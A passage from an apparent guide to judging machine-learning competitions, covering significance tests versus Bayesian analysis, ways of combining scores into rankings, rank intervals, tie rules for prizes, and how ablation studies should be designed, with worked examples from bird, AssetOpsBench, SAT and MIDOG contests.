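| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

The summer result is a statistical tie. The gap of 0.26 points and p-value of 0.935 imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, and so a 95% interval from roughly 6 points in the bots' favour to 6.5 points in the professionals'. A lead of 5 points for either side would be consistent with the data, and the p-value does not mean that the teams have a 93.5% probability of being equally good. The leads of 11.3 and 8.9 points differ by much less than the uncertainty in either, so the table does not show that the bots caught up at the end of 2024 and then fell behind again.

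Wilson writes that the sample does not provide enough evidence that the professionals were ahead. The change from spring to summer was not significant either (p = 0.784). The long-term trend is still clear, because the gap fell from about 20 points to about 1 within a year. In a ranking of individuals, professionals took the top four places, ahead of every bot.

### Objections to significance tests

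Janez Demšar recommended the Wilcoxon test to machine-learning researchers in 2006. A decade later Demšar co-wrote *Time for a change*, which urges the field to abandon significance tests. Its main objection is that researchers want to know how probable it is that A is better than B, given the data, but a p-value is the probability of such data if A and B were equal. People routinely mistake one for the other.

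Another objection to these tests is that enough data can make any gap significant, because no two systems are exactly equally accurate. The paper compares two simple classifiers, naive Bayes and AODE, on a hepatitis dataset where their average accuracies differ by 0.2 points. The p-value falls from 0.077 with 15 of the 100 cross-validation results (from repeated training and testing on different splits of the data) to 0.048 with all 100, which makes the difference significant but no more important.

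Non-significant results are just as hard to interpret. On two other datasets, comparing the same two classifiers gave p-values of 0.622 and 0.598. On one, nearly all the observed differences were under 1 point, which suggests that the classifiers perform about equally well. On the other, the differences were spread much more widely, so the data give little evidence for or against a difference in performance.

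Bestgen shows that the result of a significance test can change with the random seed. The paper compares a system that estimates emotions in tweets with the same system without one component, repeating ten-fold cross-validation 20 times with different seeds. The difference in correlation was always small, between 0.006 and 0.018, but it was significant in seven of the 20 repeats, so a single run could have given either result.

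### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which expresses what the analyst believes about the gap before seeing the data. Combining it with the results gives a posterior distribution, from which the analyst can calculate the probability of any statement about the gap. *Time for a change* applies its 1-point margin for practical equivalence to the posterior, so the analyst calculates the probability that A is better by more than 1 point, that the two are practically equivalent, and that B is better by more than 1 point. If one of these probabilities exceeds 95%, the analyst draws that conclusion, and otherwise makes no decision.

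A leads B by 2 points, with a standard error of 1 point. With a flat prior, which treats all gaps as equally plausible beforehand, the probability that A is better than B is about 98%. The probability is 84% that A is better by more than 1 point, 16% that the two are practically equivalent (within 1 point of each other), and about 0.1% that B is better by more than 1 point. None of these last three probabilities reaches 95%, so A does not count as the winner.

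*Time for a change* compares this method with a significance test on ten pairs of classifiers and 54 datasets, or 540 comparisons:

| Significance test | Comparisons | Bayesian: practically different | Bayesian: practically equivalent | Bayesian: no decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 199 | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant | 341 | 0 | 74 | 267 |

The Bayesian method confirmed 71% of the significant differences and found 74 cases of practical equivalence that a significance test could not have established. Forty of those cases came from comparing a decision tree with a slightly modified version of itself.

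The same two decision trees are the clearest example of a difference that is statistically significant but unimportant. Over all 54 datasets, the Wilcoxon test gave a p-value below 0.001 for the difference between them, while the Bayesian version of the test gave a probability of nearly 100% that they are practically equivalent.

### Do competitions still need significance tests?

On a single dataset, the two approaches give the same numbers and differ only in interpretation, because *Time for a change* uses a prior that makes the posterior identical to the curve that the corresponding t-test uses. Much of the Bayesian approach's advantage comes from the 1-point margin, which a confidence interval can also use. The entries are practically equivalent if the whole interval for their gap lies within 1 point of zero, and the lead is large enough to matter if the interval lies entirely above 1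 point.

The prior is harder to agree on when money is involved. Suppose the bird organisers expected the leading entries to be similar, so they used a prior for the gap centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. The probability that A is better by more than 1 point would then fall from 84% to about 50%. Either prior is defensible, and the team behind A would object to the second. *Time for a change* found that changing its prior hardly affected the results, but it used 54 datasets and a prior worth only one extra observation. A significance test needs no prior, and organisers can state its error rate in the rules.

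Some of the objections also have less force in a competition. Organisers fix the size of the test set before they see any scores, so nobody can keep adding data until a difference becomes significant. Awarding a prize requires a yes-or-no decision, and the 95% rule in the Bayesian method is itself a threshold. *Time for a change* acknowledges that automatic decisions from the posterior bring back some of the black-and-white thinking it criticises.

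Organisers can at least set the Bayesian threshold according to how bad they consider a wrong decision. The 95% rule follows from treating a wrong decision as 20 times as bad as no decision. If the bird organisers thought that naming the wrong winner was only four times as bad as leaving the question open, the threshold would be 75%, and A's 84% under the flat prior would be enough to name it the winner.

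For a prize, a paired test named in the rules is the better tool, because entrants can check it and it does not depend on anyone's prior. For the scientific report, organisers should give the interval for the gap and compare it with the smallest meaningful difference. The following examples assume that two entries disagree on 10% of the images and that, as in the bird competition, 1 point is the smallest gap that matters:

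| Test images | Observed gap | 95% interval for the gap | Significant? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3 points | −1.7 to 2.3 | No | Either entry could be better by enough to matter |
| 20,000 | 0.3 points | −0.1 to 0.7 | No | Practically equivalent |
| 100,000 | 0.3 points | 0.1 to 0.5 | Yes | A real lead, but too small to matter |
| 1,000 | 2 points | 0.0 to 4.0 | Borderline | The lead may or may not matter |
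| 10,000 | 2 points | 1.4 to 2.6 | Yes | A lead that matters |

A lead of 0.3 points would save the bird scheme 150 corrections a year, far fewer than the 500 needed to justify changing software, however small the p-value. Entry A's 2-point lead would save 1,000, but the interval for that saving runs from almost none to about 2,000.

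## Combining scores into a ranking

In the bird competition, the organisers can rank entries by accuracy. Many contests have several tasks or metrics, so their organisers need a rule for combining the scores into one ranking. Different rules can produce different winners from the same scores.

### Mean, median, average rank and pairwise wins

Pavão calls each task or metric a "judge" and gives an example with three candidates and four judges. The last three columns apply three common rules to the scores:

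| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Mean | Median | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.55 | 2 |
| Candidate 3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.60 | 2 |

The mean puts candidate 1 first, while the median ties candidates 1 and 3. To get the average rank, organisers rank the candidates separately for each judge and average their places. The first three judges place candidate 1 first, third and second. Candidates 2 and 3 also each get one first, one second and one third place from these judges. The fourth judge ties all three, which gives each a rank of 2, so every candidate averages 2.

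Organisers can also compare two candidates at a time and count how many judges prefer each. Candidate 1 beats candidate 2, candidate 2 beats candidate 3, and candidate 3 beats candidate 1, each by two judges to one. This is a Condorcet cycle, so no order of the three agrees with all of these results. Copeland's method, which gives a candidate a point for each rival it beats, leaves them tied too.

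The mean can separate the candidates because it uses the size of the gaps between scores. If judge 3 had given candidate 1 a score of 0.6 instead of 0.7, the mean would also tie all three, although no judge's ordering would change. Using the size of the gaps makes sense if 0.1 is worth the same from every judge, as in repeated runs of one test, but not if one judge measures accuracy and another measures seconds. Average rank avoids the problem of units, but it counts a win by 0.001 as much as a win by 0.5.

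Pavão recommends average rank because in experiments on machine-learning benchmarks it gave stable rankings that generalised well to new tasks. Organisers can give more weight to judges that matter more.

### Ranking before or after averaging over cases

Organisers face a similar choice within a single task. Suppose two entries outline tumours in scans of three patients, and the metric is the Dice score:

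| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Mean score | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry X | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.63 | 1.33 |
| Entry Y | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 1.67 |

If the organisers average the scores and then rank the entries, Y wins. If they rank the entries for each patient and then average the ranks, X wins, because its failure on patient 3 moves it down only one place. Organisers should average first if such failures matter. Ranking first is better when scores are not comparable between cases, for instance when forecasting errors are naturally larger for products with high sales.

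For accuracy, averaging the entries' scores over the images gives the same ranking as averaging their places on each image. If $k$ of $M$ entries name an image correctly, those entries share the average place $(k+1)/2$ and the others share a place $M/2$ lower. This gap is the same for every image, so the difference between two entries' average places is proportional to the difference in their accuracy.

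### What Gibbard's theorem rules out

Pavão cites Allan Gibbard's theorem about collective decisions. With more than two candidates, a rule that involves no chance must either let one judge dictate the result or allow tactical voting, in which a judge can sometimes get a better result by misreporting its preferences.

People can change the "votes", even though tasks and metrics have no preferences to misreport. For example, a team can train on the test data of a few tasks, and an organiser can change the scale of a metric. The theorem gives organisers a reason to stop looking for a rule that nobody could manipulate, but it does not show how hard a given rule is to manipulate.

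*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats tasks as voters and calculates how many a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top of the ranking. It assumes that training on a task lifts the model to first place on that task and leaves its other scores unchanged. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 language models, the median model needed 13 tasks when scores were combined by mean, 12 by median or pairwise majority, and 22 by average win rate (the share of rivals a model beats on a task, averaged over tasks). On the 57 subjects of MMLU, the median model needed 16 by mean and 44.5 by win rate.

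Win rate gives the same order as average rank if no models tie within a task, so these results also favour average rank. But under average rank, the order of two entries can depend on who else enters. Suppose X beats Y on one task and Y beats X on another, so that both average 1.5. If X's team registers a slightly weaker copy of X, the ranks become:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
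| X | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Y | 3 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Copy of X | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

X now wins without having improved. The mean does not have this weakness.

An extra entry can have this effect by accident too. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, averaged language models' ranks on accuracy, speed and output length for each MMLU subject. On high school world history, they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already in the table. Claude 3 Opus then fell from third to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, because Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects and majority cycles in 51. They were searching for these cases, so the counts show that reversals and cycles are easy to find but not how often they occur in a typical leaderboard.

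Cycles cannot occur if the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others progressively lower as you move away from it in either direction. The metrics met this condition on every subject in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics that the researchers tried. Organisers can run the same check on their baselines before choosing a rule.

### The AssetOpsBench contest

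In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) analyse a contest they ran at an Indian data-science conference. Teams built AI agents that answer questions about industrial equipment, such as which failures of a chiller its temperature sensors can detect. All entries used the same language model. In the planning track, teams could change only the instructions that break a question into steps, and in the execution track only the code that carries out the steps. Of 149 registered teams, 24 got a score and 11 competed in both tracks, as the final ranking required.

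The organisers tested each entry on 11 public questions, which they called scenarios, and later on 11 hidden ones. Each scenario was worth about 9.09 points out of 100. They combined the scores for each track $t$ into

$$C_t=0.6\,S_t^{\text{public}}+0.3\,S_t^{\text{hidden}}+0.1\,\tau_t$$

and calculated the final score as $F=0.4\,C_{\text{plan}}+0.6\,C_{\text{exec}}$. The term $\tau$, called t-match, measures semantic similarity.

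The public and hidden scores ran from 0 to 100, but t-match ran from 0 to 1. It therefore added at most 0.05 points to a track score, although the formula appears to give it a tenth of the weight. Multiplying t-match by 100 would have changed the winner, and so would weighting the two tracks equally:

| Formula | First | Second | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | Smart Maintenance Crew | WaterLevel | 0.227 |
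| Without t-match | Smart Maintenance Crew | WaterLevel | 0.230 |
| t-match multiplied by 100 | WaterLevel | Smart Maintenance Crew | 0.126 |
| Equal weight for both tracks | WaterLevel | Smart Maintenance Crew | 0.398 |

If the organisers meant t-match to count for 10%, they gave first place to the wrong team. They could have found the mistake by scoring a few mock entries and multiplying each term's weight by the spread of its scores. That product determines how much a term affects the order. Even a term on the right scale has no effect if every entry gets the same score on it.

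The leads were also small compared with the value of one scenario. Even a hidden planning scenario, the least valuable kind, was worth $0.4\times0.3\times9.09\approx1.09$ points, almost five times the winner's lead. LostSouls finished third with 51.864 points and BlueCube fourth with 51.863. The published track scores imply that both teams earned 51.818 points from the scenarios, so t-match and rounding decided third place.

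### Varying the formula

Patel and colleagues then recomputed the ranking under 80 variants of the formula, varying the weight of the execution track from 0 to 1 and multiplying t-match by factors from 1 to 100. The official winner stayed first in 44% of the variants. Kendall's τ between the official ranking and the alternatives averaged 0.61. τ is the share of pairs of teams in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so two rankings with a τ of 0.61 agree on about 80% of pairs.

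The 44% depends on which variants the researchers included, so it is not the probability that the winner was the best team. Some of those variants, such as ignoring one track completely, would be hard to defend. But the two single changes in the table are both reasonable, and each produces a different winner.

Organisers can run this kind of sensitivity analysis on baselines and settle on the formula before the contest. If they run it afterwards, they should list the variants they consider defensible before looking at the results and report which places change, but they should not use the analysis to choose a new winner.

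### What 11 scenarios can show

In the execution track, public and hidden scores had a rank correlation of −0.13 across 13 entries. This sample is too small to support Patel and colleagues' conclusion that public execution scores "carry no signal about hidden performance". An approximate 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.6 to 0.5, so public scores could have been misleading or moderately useful.

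Each score is also noisy. If an agent completes 55% of such scenarios in the long run, its score on a set of 11 has a standard error of 15 points. The leader on the public execution scenarios fell from 72.73 to 45.45, a difference of three scenarios. If the teams' true success rates had a standard deviation of 10 points and the errors in their scores were independent, the expected correlation between the two scores would be $10^2/(10^2+15^2)\approx0.31$. The observed correlation among 13 teams would then be negative about one time in six.

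Noise is a plausible explanation because the hidden questions closely resembled the public ones. In one public scenario, the task was to find all events at a piece of equipment in June 2020, and the hidden counterpart covered only the first week of that month.

In the planning track, public scores were more informative, with a rank correlation of 0.69 across 20 entries. But four teams tied for the highest public score, 72.73, and the code of one of their entries matched the organisers' starter template. That entry's hidden score of 54.55 was higher than the 45.45 of the planning entry that helped Smart Maintenance Crew win. Patel and colleagues recommend more scenarios or partial credit. The public scenarios also counted twice as much as the hidden ones, although teams could submit up to 50 times and tune to them.

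### Rank intervals

A single rank hides all of this uncertainty. A rank interval gives the range of places that an entry could hold in the whole population of cases. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, an interval counts as valid if the probability that it misses the true rank is no higher than a chosen limit, usually 5%. Organisers can build one from paired tests. With $m$ entries, the interval for an entry is

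$$[\,1+\text{number significantly better},\ \ m-\text{number significantly worse}\,].$$

In the bird competition, entry A beat C and D but tied with B. Suppose that no test separates B, C and D from one another and that all four beat the other 96 entries. The rule then gives:

| Entry | Significantly better entries | Significantly worse entries | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 98 | 1–2 |
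| B | 0 | 96 | 1–4 |
| C | 1 | 96 | 2–4 |
| D | 1 | 96 | 2–4 |

A and B could each be the best entry, while C and D could not. These intervals use the earlier correction for A's own comparisons. For a 95% guarantee across all 100 intervals at once, the organisers would need a stricter correction, which would widen the intervals.

Bootstrapping the test cases and reporting the range of ranks that each entry gets can produce ranges that are too narrow. In *Ranking the scores of algorithms with confidence*, Foucart, Elskens and Decaestecker simulated five equally good algorithms and found that this method wrongly excluded some ranks in about 30% of simulations. With ten algorithms, it did so in over 90%. The resamples centre on the observed gaps, so an algorithm that was lucky in the original sample also does well in most of them. The counting rule's error rate stayed below 5% with each set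 of paired tests they tried. They recommend first testing whether the algorithms differ at all and giving every algorithm the full range of ranks if the test finds no difference.

*TraceDance* (2026), which builds benchmarks from records of AI agents at work, uses the shortcut for nine language models on 107 benchmarks. It puts Claude Opus 4.8 first, four models in places 2 to 5 and four in places 6 to 9. Paired intervals for the gaps between groups also support this grouping. The top model leads the next by 4.2 points (interval 1.7 to 6.6), and that interval would still exclude zero after a correction for all 36 pairs of models. The smallest gap between the second and third groups is 3.7 points (interval 0.9 to 6.4), and its interval probably would not exclude zero after the same correction.

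### Groups of tied entries

Organisers may prefer to publish groups of tied entries. Fawcett, Vallati and colleagues (2023), in *Competitions in AI*, describe a method for contests between solvers, programs that all attempt the same set of problems:

1. Bootstrap the problems 10,000 times and compute every solver's score on each redraw with the official rules.
2. Take the solver that comes first most often.
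3. For each rival, calculate the share of redraws in which that solver does no better than the rival. Treat this share as a p-value and apply Holm's correction.
4. Put the solver and every rival that the test does not separate from it in the first group.
5. Remove this group and repeat from step 2 with the remaining solvers.

They applied it to the main track of the 2016 SAT Competition, in which 29 solvers tried to determine whether logical formulas can be satisfied. The official winner came first in only 38.16% of the redraws, and 17 solvers tied for first place. For 36 of the 500 problems, removing that problem alone changed the order of the top three.

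In another track of the same competition, the method produced a clear winner, with four solvers tied for second. The groups occasionally reversed the official order. For example, one solver in 14th place joined the first group while the solver in 13th did not. This can happen because a solver that is consistently slightly worse than the winner is easier to separate from it than one that does much better on some problems and much worse on others.

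The test in step 3 is one-sided even though the leader was chosen using the same data. A two-sided test would produce tied groups at least as large. Fawcett and colleagues acknowledge that they limit the risk of error within each group but not across the whole sequence. Because the method compares each solver only with the leader of its round, a solver near the bottom of the first group may be indistinguishable from the best in the second. Rank intervals do not separate solvers into groups this way.

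### Predicting ranks on a new task

A user with a new task needs to know where a model is likely to rank on it. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) first use the counting rule to compute a rank interval for every model on every task. For each model, they then sort the lower and upper ends of its intervals separately and drop a share of the most extreme values.

They applied this to TabArena, a benchmark with 51 tabular datasets. For each model they took the 13th-smallest lower end and the 39th-smallest upper end. If the datasets are a random sample of those that users care about, this interval is guaranteed to contain the model's rank on a new dataset at least 45% of the time. To guarantee 90%, they would have to take the smallest lower end and the largest upper end, which could make the intervals too wide to be useful, so even 51 tasks allow only loose predictions.

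An average over all MMLU subjects hides how well each subject separates the models. The 15 language models could not be told apart on abstract algebra, but high school macroeconomics separated them into clear groups.

### Watching a leaderboard while scoring continues

The intervals described so far are valid only if organisers compute them once, on a number of cases fixed in advance. If they check after every batch and stop when the order looks clear, they have many chances to be wrong. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked the ranking 200 times. Standard rank intervals with a 5% error limit were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test.

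Their alternative uses imaginary bets. For each pair of models, such as A and B, a gambler starts with 1 unit and stakes a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of it on each new case:

- If only A is right, the gambler's money grows by a factor of $1+\lambda$.
- If only B is right, it shrinks by a factor of $1-\lambda$.
- If both are right or both are wrong, it stays the same.

If A is no better than B, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the probability that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, however often anyone checks. The method starts with all possible orderings of the models and eliminates an ordering when the bets against it average 20 units. It reports only what is true in all the remaining orderings.

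For entries A and B, a gambler who split the money evenly between stakes of 3%, 6%, 12%, 25% and 50% would have about 3.3 units after the 1,000 bird photographs, which is far too little to separate the entries. In the simulation of six equal models, the method produced a false statement in 1.6% of runs.

The betting method can also save computing, because organisers can stop testing a model once its position is clear enough. With results from 395 language models on MMLU, the method determined whether each one was in the top three using 6.2% of the full evaluation. If organisers plan to check the ranking early only once, standard intervals separate more models. The betting method requires a fixed list of models and a random order of cases, so it suits a final phase that needs a lot of computing better than a public leaderboard that keeps adding new entries.

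### One prize and several tied entries

Fawcett and colleagues find a 17-way tie unsatisfying, but think naming a winner based on noise is worse. Their concern is the scientific conclusion, and they do not argue that the SAT Competition should have awarded 17 gold medals. Organisers can award prizes according to the rules and still publish a ranking that separates entries only where the data support it.

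Organisers still need a rule for the money, and each of the usual ones has a drawback:

| Rule for entries that tie | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Highest score wins, as in the wheat contest | Luck may decide between close entries |
| Earliest submission wins | Being early says nothing about quality |
| A second criterion decides | It must matter in its own right |
| Highest median score over many redraws wins, as Fawcett and colleagues suggest | For accuracy, the median is almost the same as the original score |
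| Tied entries share the prize | A small test set produces many winners |
| Tied entries compete again on new cases | New cases take time and money |

According to Pavão, the feature-selection contest broke ties in favour of the team with fewer features, but only if their feature counts differed by more than 5%. Otherwise, the winner was the entry that had selected fewer "probes", meaningless features that the organisers had planted in the data. Both criteria measured how well teams selected features, which makes them easier to defend than submission time.

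Sharing the prize is the most honest rule when the data cannot separate the entries. But it gives teams a reason to submit near-copies under several accounts, since each copy that ties would earn another share. Organisers who share prizes should count only one entry per team and check finalists' code for duplicates.

If the bird organisers had wanted a single winner instead of a shared prize, they could have reserved photographs for a second round between A and B. With a true gap of 2 points, they would need about 2,000 new photographs for an 80% chance of a significant result. They would also have to say in advance what happens if the second round ends in another tie.

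## Using ablations to find out why an entry won

Entry A scored 86% in the bird competition. Suppose its team credits two changes to a standard image classifier. Part X is a specially trained network that enlarges each photograph, and part Y is a bigger classifier. The organisers build every version of the system and get these accuracies:

| | Without Y | With Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Without X** | 80 | 82 |
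| **With X** | 82 | 86 |

The two parts together are worth 6 points. How much of that each part gets depends on which ablation the organisers run.

### Four designs that give different answers

Krishnamachari describes three ways to ablate a system, and a fourth is to test all combinations:

- Remove one part from the full system. The score falls from 86 to 82 whichever part goes, so X and Y each get 4 points.
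- Add one part to the baseline. The score rises from 80 to 82 either way, so each part gets 2 points.
- Swap a part for a simple substitute. If ordinary enlargement in place of X gives 85.5, the special network is worth only half a point, and most of X's 4 points come from having larger images.
- Test all combinations, as in the table.

The credits from removal add up to 8 points and those from addition to 4, although the real gain is 6. Only the full table explains the mismatch, which is called an interaction:

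$$86-82-82+80=2.$$

X adds 2 points without Y and 4 points with it, probably because a bigger classifier can make better use of the extra detail. Averaging the two values credits each part with 3 points, which add up to the combined gain of 6.

Removal is the right design for someone who runs entry A and is deciding whether to drop X to save computing time. Addition suits a researcher who has only the baseline and is considering X alone. Many papers instead add parts one after another and report the gain from each step. In this example, the part added first gains 2 points and the part added second gains 4, so the order determines which part looks more important.

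Interactions can also go the other way, with either part able to replace the other. If the baseline scored 80, and X alone, Y alone and both together each scored 86, removing either part from the full entry would not change the score. A team that only removed one part at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though having at least one of them adds 6 points.

*QueryFormer* (2026) describes the winning entry in the industrial track of the KDD Cup 2026 Tencent UniRec Challenge, which scored teams by AUC. Its developers removed four mechanisms from their neural network, first one at a time and then all together. Removing all four lowered AUC by 0.00110, which they take as proof that the benefits are additive. That total would show additivity only if the four single losses added up to roughly the same amount. A larger or smaller sum would mean that the mechanisms interact.

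The total is still informative because the entry beat the runner-up by only 0.00037. If removing the four mechanisms had lowered the score by the same amount on the final test data, the entry would have scored 0.83144, just below the third-placed team's 0.83145. Making the model slightly larger after the contest added 0.00017, almost half the winning margin, so model size also matters when margins are this small.

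### What the full set of combinations costs

If each of $k$ parts can be present or absent, there are $2^k$ combinations. The table assumes ten parts, five training runs per system and 24 GPU hours per run, which was the median for a final submission in the medical-imaging survey.

| Design | Systems to train | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each part | 11 | 1,320 |
| Remove each part and each pair | 56 | 6,720 |
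| All combinations | 1,024 | 122,880 |

The last row would take one GPU 14 years. When the full grid needs too much compute, Krishnamachari suggests a fractional factorial design, which runs a balanced subset of the combinations. For five parts, 16 of the 32 combinations are enough to estimate each part's average effect. Eight of them include the part, eight do not, and the other parts are spread evenly over both groups. This design cannot separate the effect of one part from a joint interaction among the other four, but such an interaction is usually small.

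Most organisers can manage with fewer runs. They can remove each part in turn, then test all combinations of the two or three parts that matter most. Testing all combinations of three parts takes only eight systems, or 960 GPU hours under the same assumptions. Organisers should also remove groups of parts that do similar jobs, since removing one part at a time misses redundancy.

### Conditions for a sound ablation

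A team usually chooses settings such as the learning rate for the complete system. If it removes a part without retuning them, the ablation nearly always overstates how much that part contributes. Suppose entry A scores 86 with X. Without X, it scores 82 with the old settings and 84 after retuning. X is then worth 2 points, and the other 2 points of the drop came from settings that didn't suit the smaller system.

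Retuning all 11 systems in the table, with 20 settings each, would take 5,280 GPU hours, four times as many as the ablation itself. Researchers without that much compute can still make a narrower claim by reporting the result as the effect of deleting a part from a finished system.

The tuning budgets must also be equal. If a team tries 100 settings for its own method and five for the baseline, its method is more likely to get good settings and also more likely to get a lucky score. If equally good settings differ by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points on the validation data, the best of 100 will look about 1.25 points better than average and the best of five about 0.6. Testing the chosen settings on fresh data removes this luck, but the team's method still benefits from the larger search.

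Weak baselines can exaggerate an improvement, as research on optimisers, the rules that adjust a network's weights during training, shows. AdamW has long been the standard optimiser for training language models, and developers of newer ones have claimed to be 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned the competing optimisers carefully and compared them at the end of training. The best alternatives were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. The newer optimisers are therefore faster, but much of their claimed advantage came from weak baselines and limited tests. A fair comparison also requires tuning each optimiser separately, because settings that suit one can be poor for another.

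Each version also needs several training runs, and the difference between the two scores needs an interval, as well as each score. Both versions should use the same training splits and test cases, so that the comparison is paired in training as well as in testing. Using the same random seed helps less than people expect, because removing part of a network changes which weights are initialised, so the same seed no longer gives the same starting point.

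Small effects are hard to measure even then. If two versions of entry A disagree on 4% of the 1,000 test images, the 95% interval for their difference is about ±1.2 points from the choice of images alone, which is too wide to detect a part that adds half a point. Krishnamachari also advises testing under all the conditions that the main result covers, since a part can help on average but hurt in difficult cases. When there are many parts, he recommends correcting for multiple comparisons.

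Finally, the ablation needs data that did not influence the design. Parts that a team kept because they raised its public score will look useful on the public test set again. A team that chooses parts by their scores on the final test set no longer has any clean data. Organisers who ablate an entry after the deadline can use the final test set, provided they use it only to describe the entry and not to build a better one.

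### Why comparing teams is not an ablation

Entries differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to explain a win by looking at what the top teams have in common, as organisers often do. In the Random Promoter DREAM Challenge of 2022, teams predicted how strongly short DNA sequences switch on a gene in yeast. *A community effort to optimize sequence-based deep learning models of gene regulation* (Rafi, Nogina and colleagues, 2024) lists the main choices of the leading teams. The winner used a convolutional network with 1.9 million parameters, and the third-placed team used a transformer with 47.4 million. The two teams also differed in how they encoded the DNA, how much surrounding sequence they included, and which optimiser and training objective they used, so their scores cannot show which of these choices mattered.

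The fact that all the winners share a feature is weak evidence that it explains why they won. The four awarded entries in the airflow contest all processed the shape of the wing section in some special way, and Yagoubi and colleagues conclude that building in geometry "proved essential". That would follow if entries without such a step had failed for lack of it, but nobody tested this. A test of this kind did not show that mixup, which all three wheat winners used, was essential.

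Correlations across a whole field of entries have the same weakness. Bruintjes and colleagues found that entries to their contests on learning from little data scored higher if they combined more types of network or used more data augmentations, and this held in each contest they examined. Both may be important factors in success, as they believe, but a team with more time and computing power can add more networks, more augmentations and more careful tuning, and any one of these could produce both correlations.

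### What the survey of 80 competitions found

Eisenmann and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to learn from such comparisons. They asked participants about their teams, methods and working habits before the final rankings were known, so that the results could not affect their answers. They fitted a logistic mixed model to 249 responses from one of the two conferences to estimate how each characteristic changed the odds of winning, allowing for differences between competitions.

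The eight characteristics that passed the 5% threshold before correction included the number of developers, the time spent on preprocessing and augmentation, the type of network, and whether the team used the competition's metric in its hyperparameter search. Eisenmann and colleagues extracted more than 100 characteristics, so chance alone could explain about five of the eight.

In a further analysis of characteristics that experts had selected, only determination to win separated winners from the rest. Among winners, 64% reported it, compared with 40% of others. The characteristic that separated the top 30% from the rest was using the competition's metric during the hyperparameter search.

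They also asked 38 winners what had helped them win. The winners rated three strategies most highly: analysing failures, knowing the state of the art, and designing the method around the metric. All the winners had used data augmentation, but so had 85% of participants in the main survey, so most winning entries would include it even if it didn't help. A winner's opinion that a component helped is also weak evidence unless the winner has tested the system without it.

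Eisenmann and colleagues chose a survey partly because ablations cover only a few aspects of a finished entry and use a lot of energy. The survey also covered working habits, which are not part of the program and so cannot be ablated. Winners spent 10% of their development time analysing failures, while other participants spent 5%. Such findings suggest what to test, but they do not show that a weaker team would win by copying the habit. A team may have time to analyse failures because its system already works.

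### An ablation run by the organisers

MIDOG 2025, a contest on analysing dividing cells in images of tumours, had one track for detecting the cells and another for classifying them as normal or abnormal. Its organisers tested two popular techniques in *Mitosis Detection in the Wild* (Aubreville, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). Ensembling combines the predictions of several models. Test-time augmentation runs one model on altered copies of the same image, such as rotated ones, and combines the predictions.

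Teams had submitted complete programs, and most agreed to let the organisers modify them. The organisers proceeded as follows:

1. They re-ran the unmodified programs to check that they reproduced the official scores. On the detection track the largest change was 0.18 points.
2. They read each program's code and compared it with the team's written description.
3. They replaced the code for test-time augmentation so that the program saw each image only once, in its original orientation.
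4. Separately, they switched off ensembling by running each of a team's models alone and averaging the resulting scores.

The table shows their results next to a simple comparison of teams, calculated from the published leaderboards. Gains are in percentage points of F1 for detection and of balanced accuracy for classification.

| Technique | Track | Average score of teams using it, minus that of teams not using it | Average gain within the same entries |
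|---|---|---|---|
| Ensembling | Detection | +4.5 | +1.5 |
| Ensembling | Classification | −0.4 | +1.3 |
| Test-time augmentation | Detection | +4.4 | +0.3 |
| Test-time augmentation | Classification | +3.0 | +0.3 |

Test-time augmentation contributed almost nothing in the ablation, and its median gain on detection was slightly negative. Comparing teams makes it look very valuable because stronger teams used it more often, including three of the top five detection teams. Comparing teams also makes ensembling look slightly harmful on the classification track, because of a single weak entry that came last with 0.671. Without that entry, the difference between teams that used ensembling and teams that didn't changes from −0.4 to +1.3.

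The ablation covers only six entries with ensembling and four with test-time augmentation on the detection track, and eight and seven on the other. The median gain from ensembling on detection was only 0.9 points, so a few teams gained much more than the rest. Aubreville and colleagues do not describe retuning the single models. A detector reports a cell only when its confidence is above some threshold, and a threshold chosen for an ensemble may be wrong for one of its members, which would exaggerate the benefit of ensembling. Using the final test set is less of a problem, because each team could submit to it only once.

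The winning detection entry combined three models and led the runner-up, which used one, by 1.8 points. If ensembling gave the winner the average gain of 1.5 points, it accounts for most of the lead. Ensembling also helped more on harder material, adding 2.2 points in regions full of lookalikes, compared with 1.4 in the regions that pathologists normally choose for counting cells. The winner of the classification track used no ensemble.

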